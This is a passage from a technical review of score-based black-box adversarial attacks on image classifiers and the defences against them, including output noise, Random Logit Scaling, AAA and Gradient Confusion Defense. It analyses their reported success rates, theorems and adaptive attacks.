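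With $\nu$ = 0.02, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. NES still failed on only 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 24.5% of ImageNet images after the team tuned its trial step. Fine-tuning the networks on noisy images let the team raise $\nu$ to 0.05, and the failure rates rose to 51.6% and 42.1%. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the increase on CIFAR-10, where it raised the failure rate to 40.7% without any noise in the answers. On ImageNet, fine-tuning alone gave a failure rate of only 3%.

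### What averaging costs

The attacker can submit each image $M$ times and average the answers, a technique called expectation over transformation. This divides the defender's contribution to the variance by $M$. At a ratio of 20, the attacker needs 800 repeats to reduce that contribution to the size of the ordinary sampling error.

Those repeats use up queries that could have tested new directions. For a fixed number of queries, the squared cosine is roughly proportional to $1/(M + 2(\nu/\mu)^2)$. When $\nu/\mu$ is 20, raising $M$ from one reading to ten increases the denominator from 801 to 810, which lowers the squared cosine by about 1%. The table shows failure rates from Qin and colleagues' tests of NES at this ratio and of Square Attack with longer steps.

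| Attack and query budget | 1 reading | 5 readings | 10 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| NES, CIFAR-10, 10,000 per reading | 48.4% | 36.1% | 34.2% |
| NES, ImageNet, 10,000 queries | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| NES, ImageNet, 10,000 per reading | 76.2% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| Square Attack, ImageNet, 10,000 queries | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |

NES behaved much as the formula predicts. It improved clearly when the total number of queries grew, but repeating queries within a fixed budget made little difference. Square Attack gained from repeats even within a fixed budget, because a tenth of the budget is normally enough for it and averaging makes it less likely to store an accidentally low reading that no later candidate can beat.

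Qin and colleagues also argue from theory that averaging has a limited effect, because their bound on the attacker's remaining gradient contains a term proportional to $\nu^4/\mu^2$ that does not vanish however large $M$ becomes. But this term comes from the proof technique. With unlimited repeats, the attacker would know the smoothed function $f_\nu$ exactly at each queried point, and estimating its gradient would involve only the usual sampling error. Ten repeats at a ratio of 20 are far too few to reveal a limit even if one existed.

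### Noise added to the scores

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise only where the classifier is unsure. If $F(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, the system returns

$$F_{\text{def}}(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if the top probability exceeds } \theta \\ F(x) + V & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $V$ adds an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every class. Most ordinary images get a confident prediction and so an exact answer. With $\theta$ = 0.3 and $\sigma$ = 0.1, accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 1 point, compared with nearly 5 points for thresholds above 0.6.

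In targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, this setting cut NES's success rate from 100% to 8% and SimBA's from 96.5% to 2%. In untargeted attacks, SimBA still succeeded on 96% of images and Square Attack on 38%. Raising the threshold to 0.4 stopped SimBA completely, which suggests that its images had been misclassified with a top probability between 0.3 and 0.4, where the defence was off. Square Attack still succeeded on 30%.

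This noise doesn't shrink as the true gradient does, so it does the most damage where the gradient is small. Comparing the margins of two images involves four noisy scores and has an error of 0.2. To reduce that to 0.01, an attacker has to average 400 readings of each image. Aithal and Li gave some attacks budgets of up to ten billion queries and found little improvement, but they didn't add averaging to the attacks. Without averaging, a larger budget just lets a misled search run longer. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* claims only that output noise works against attackers who make a realistic number of queries.

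*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defence, RLS, that multiplies all logits by one random factor, for instance between 0.5 and 10, before converting them to probabilities. This avoids the loss of accuracy because the order of the classes stays the same, but the reported confidence can change a lot. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 1, the leading class gets 62% with a factor of 0.5 and 99.995% with a factor of 10.

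The attacker can still average out the noise, but this takes many readings. In this example, the average margin falls from 0.900 to 0.885 once the attacker has narrowed the logit gap to 0.9. A single reading varies by about 0.175, so the attacker needs roughly 250 readings of each image to bring the error in the comparison down to that 0.015 difference. The same factor multiplies every logit, so the errors in the returned scores are correlated, and an attack that exploited this might need fewer readings.

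On an ImageNet ResNet-50, RLS cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.6% and NES's from 99.3% to 57.8%. Widening the range of factors to 0.5–1,000 cut Square Attack's success rate to 48.5%, and its successful runs took 14 queries on average. Apparently the attack either succeeded almost at once or got stuck because a reading was low by chance and later candidates couldn't beat it.

In a test on CIFAR-10, Dashtbani and colleagues let Square Attack average ten readings per image, with up to ten times as many queries. Against input noise of 0.01, its success rate rose from 56.8% to 82.7%. Against RLS, it rose from 40.5% to 55.5% with the narrow range, but only from 36.3% to 42.5% with the wide one. With a logit gap of 1, any factor above about 17 makes the margin round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Fewer than 2% of the factors in the wide range are below that threshold, so most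 readings carry no information that averaging could recover. However, RLS makes the reported confidence less reliable, and with the narrow range the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.7% to 4.0%.

### Scores that slope the wrong way

AAA, the defence mentioned at the start for hiding an attack's progress, changes scores systematically. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, who are a different team from the one behind HopSkipJumpAttack, divide the possible values of the margin $l$, measured in logits, into intervals of width $\tau$. Let $c$ be the midpoint of the interval that contains $l$. The linear version of the defence aims to report

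$$l' = c - \alpha\,(l - c) .$$

With the paper's settings, $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$, a true margin of 5 becomes 1, a margin of 4 becomes 2, and a margin of 1 becomes 5. An attacker who is approaching the decision boundary sees the reported margin rise. The predicted class stays the same because the reported margin stays positive. A second version uses a sine wave:

$$l' = l - \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\pi\Big(1 - \frac{2(l-c)}{\tau}\Big)\right).$$

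To find where this reverses the apparent slope, differentiate with respect to $l$:

$$\frac{dl'}{dl} = 1 - 2\pi\alpha\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(l-c)}{\tau}\right).$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.7, the setting for this version, the derivative is negative in the middle 43% of each interval. Consider an attack that lowers the true margin steadily from 6 to 0. The reported margin falls to 0.19 when the true margin is 4.28, rises to 5.81 when the true margin is 1.72, and then falls to zero. A search that takes short steps and accepts only improvements stops at a true margin of 4.28. This point is a local minimum of the reported margin, although the true margin would keep falling if the search continued in the same direction.

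Chen and colleagues choose logits that give roughly this margin while keeping the top probability close to a calibrated value. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, a network defended by AAA kept 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence. Chen and colleagues don't claim that AAA makes the network itself more robust.

Averaging is useless here because the system gives the same answer each time a query is repeated. Switching between lowering and raising the loss, as Fu and colleagues did, works much better. When Dashtbani and colleagues added this switching to Square Attack, its success rate against the sine version rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, while the average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946. The scores the modified attack received were no more accurate than before, so the false minima must have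 stopped many of the original runs.

### Choosing scores to misdirect the gradient

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes a more general method, the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD). For each image, it looks for altered probabilities $\tilde F(x)$ whose margin $\tilde f$ has a gradient as opposed as possible to that of the true margin $f$:

$$\min_{\tilde F(x)} \; \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla\tilde f(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|F(x) - \tilde F(x)\|_1 \le \xi .$$

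The constraint limits the sum of the changes in the probabilities, with $\xi$ = 0.5 in the experiments. The defence also restores the original top class if the solution changes it, so accuracy stays the same.

This problem is circular, because the gradient of $\tilde f$ depends on how the altered scores would change at neighbouring images. GCD assumes that the altered logits respond to the pixels just as the real logits do. Let $J$ be the matrix of the logits' gradients with respect to the pixels and $\nabla_z f$ the gradient of the margin with respect to the logits. The ideal altered gradient, again with respect to the logits, is then

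$$-J^{\mathsf T}J\,\nabla_z f ,$$

and the system searches for probabilities that come close to producing it.

The assumption is doubtful. The paper justifies it by the closeness of the two sets of scores, but scores can be close in value and have very different slopes, which is the idea behind the defence. The assumption also limits what the search can achieve. Raising the top logit always raises both the reported margin and the real one, and raising any other logit never raises either, so the two gradients can't oppose each other in the space of logits. Any opposition has to come from the way $J$ mixes the classes.

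GCD nevertheless did well in experiments with 1,000 queries per image and a limit of 0.05 per pixel. The table shows attack success rates.

| Network and attack | No defence | Input noise | RLS | AAA | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: Square Attack | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: SignHunter | 99.0% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: bandit | 98.0% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
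| ImageNet, ResNet-50: bandit | 87.1% | 45.6% | 47.8% | 37.9% | 35.7% |

AAA was the better defence on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It held Square Attack to 26.7% and SignHunter to 15.1%, compared with 33.8% and 21.4% for GCD. GCD also distorts the scores more. Its changes to an ImageNet image's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA. The 0.58 average exceeds the limit of 0.5, possibly because the system rescales the probabilities after solving the problem. Inference takes about 15% longer.

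### What the theorem proves

The paper supports GCD with a theorem about a system that returns the true scores with probability $p$ and the altered ones otherwise. Let $A$ be the average squared length of the true smoothed gradient over the attack's $T$ steps, and $B$ the average product $\nabla f_\mu\cdot\nabla\tilde f_\mu$. Then

$$pA + (1-p)B \;\le\; \frac{C(p)}{\sqrt T},$$

$$C(p) = \sqrt{\frac{4d^3L^5R}{\epsilon'}\left(p + (1-p)\frac{\tilde L^2}{L^2} + 2p(1-p)\frac{\epsilon^2}{\epsilon'^2}\right)} .$$

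Here $L$ and $\tilde L$ are the steepest slopes of $f$ and $\tilde f$, $R$ is the distance limit, $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the two functions, and $\epsilon'$ is the error allowed from smoothing. Solving for $A$ gives

$$A \;\le\; \frac{C(p)}{p\sqrt T} - \frac{1-p}{p}\,B .$$

If the gradients oppose each other, $B$ is negative and the right-hand side grows. According to the paper, the attacker then needs more steps to bring the true gradient close to zero.

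The theorem gives only an upper bound on the remaining gradient, so a looser bound doesn't mean the gradient is larger. For example, an attack proven to take at most 10,000 steps without a defence and at most a million with one might take 500 steps in both cases. The main theorem of Qin and colleagues has the same weakness, but for input noise, the exact calculation on a linear function confirms that the attacker needs more queries.

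The bound also becomes uninformative at $p = 0$, the setting the paper recommends. $A$ then drops out of the theorem, leaving only $B \le C(0)/\sqrt T$. If a defence makes $B$ negative, this inequality holds from the first step, regardless of the true gradient.

A second theorem, on random search, is a lower bound on wrong decisions, which is the right kind of bound for the claim. If the angle between the two gradients is $\phi$ and $p = 0$, the search misjudges a step with a probability of at least

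$$\frac{\phi}{\pi} - \frac{\mu d}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{K}{\|\nabla f\|} + \frac{\tilde K}{\|\nabla\tilde f\|}\right),$$

where $K$ and $\tilde K$ limit how fast each gradient can change. Take an angle of 50 degrees, a 224 × 224 image, and both fractions in the brackets equal to 1. The bound is then positive only for steps shorter than about 0.0000023 per coordinate. Square Attack can change a pixel by 0.1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The case for GCD rests on the experiments.

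### What the measured angles explain

The paper also measured the angle between the exposed gradient and the true one. On ten ImageNet images, the mean angle ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many values near 50. Every mean is below 90 degrees, so an attacker who follows the exposed gradient under GCD still tends to go downhill.

A tilt of angle $\phi$ multiplies the cosine of any estimate by $\cos\phi$. Averaging doesn't remove that factor, but on a linear objective the attacker can compensate by using about $1/\cos^2\phi$ times as many directions, which is 2.4 times as many at 50 degrees and 1.3 times as many at 28 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the mean angle during Square Attack was only 25 to 28 degrees, yet GCD reduced the attack's success from 99.4% to 30.7%. Such a small tilt is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

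With AAA, the mean angle from the true direction was only 8 to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, which the paper interprets as nearly revealing that direction. But AAA still held Square Attack to 43.4%. A false local minimum can explain both numbers, because the slope the attacker sees is correct until the search reaches that minimum and stops. GCD's altered scores may contain similar traps, or isolated low values that no later candidate beats, but the paper doesn't test for either.

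Its adaptive tests used Square Attack on ViT-B/16, with two changes that an attacker who knows about the defence might make.

| Defence | Averaging ten readings | Switching direction |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| RLS | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% |

The paper ranks the defences by the attacker's better result, which puts GCD first. However, the unmodified Square Attack succeeded against GCD on 33.8% of images with the per-pixel limit. If the adaptive tests used the same limit, both changes made the attack weaker. Averaging would be expected to weaken it, because GCD gives identical answers to identical queries, so nine out of ten queries are wasted. Neither change was designed to counter a persistent bias, so the low success rates are little evidence of how well an attack designed for that would do.

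### Errors from resizing, cropping and rounding

Many systems alter an image before classifying it for reasons unrelated to defence. If a service shrinks a 448 × 448 image to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of four pixels, the attacker searches over 602,112 coordinates, but only 150,528 combinations of them affect the score. An attacker using random directions therefore needs about four times as many queries to reach the same cosine with the true gradient, unless they change each block as a unit. Cropping a 256 × 256 image to its central 224 × 224 pixels makes 23% of the coordinates irrelevant, which raises the number of random directions needed by about 31%. Neither operation creates a local minimum or biases the estimate. A crop at a random position would act as noise, because the same image could get different scores.

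Rounding does more damage when the trial step is short. Neighbouring levels of an 8-bit pixel are about 0.0039 apart. If the original pixels lie exactly on these levels, a random trial step of 0.001 changes only about 5% of them, and each of those moves by a whole level, up to twice the intended amount. An attacker who multiplies the measured slope by the intended direction gets about half the usual cosine and needs 3.7 times as many directions. At a trial step of 0.0001, practically no pixels change and the estimate is zero. Steps of 0.01 largely avoid the problem.

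Such preprocessing is a weak defence by itself. GenAttack evolves a population of images without estimating gradients. In a comparison by Aithal and Li, it still succeeded on 95% of images after the system reduced the number of pixel levels and on 89% after JPEG compression.

### What the label still reveals

RLS, AAA and GCD are designed to leave the predicted class unchanged, so a label-only attack faces the same decision boundary as before. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that label-only attacks need many more queries. These defences can therefore force an attacker to use at most as many queries as the best label-only method needs. The GCD experiments stopped at 1,000 queries per image, which is within the range of query budgets that researchers now use to compare label-only attacks.

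The boundary defence does change labels. With 1,000 classes and noise of 0.1 on each score, the largest error is typically about 0.32. An image with a top probability of 0.2 keeps its label only about one time in eight and otherwise gets a more or less random one. In targeted attacks on ImageNet with a threshold of 0.1, HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate fell from 100% to 34%, and its median distortion, averaged over pixels, rose from 0.03 to 0.11. At a threshold of 0.3, the attack never succeeded. Repeated queries would reveal the top class quickly when its probability is well above the others, because no other single label comes up often. Near the boundary, two classes have almost equal probabilities, and separating them takes far more repeats.

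Input noise also disturbs labels near the boundary. At a distortion of 5 on a 224 × 224 image, HopSkipJumpAttack's usual trial step moves the image towards or away from the boundary by less than a ten-millionth of a unit. Input noise of 0.01 moves it about 100,000 times as far along the same axis, so the label carries almost no information about the trial step. To match the noise, the attacker would need trial steps about 3.9 units long, almost as long as the distortion. Steps that long can bias the estimate if the boundary is curved, even after the noise has averaged out.
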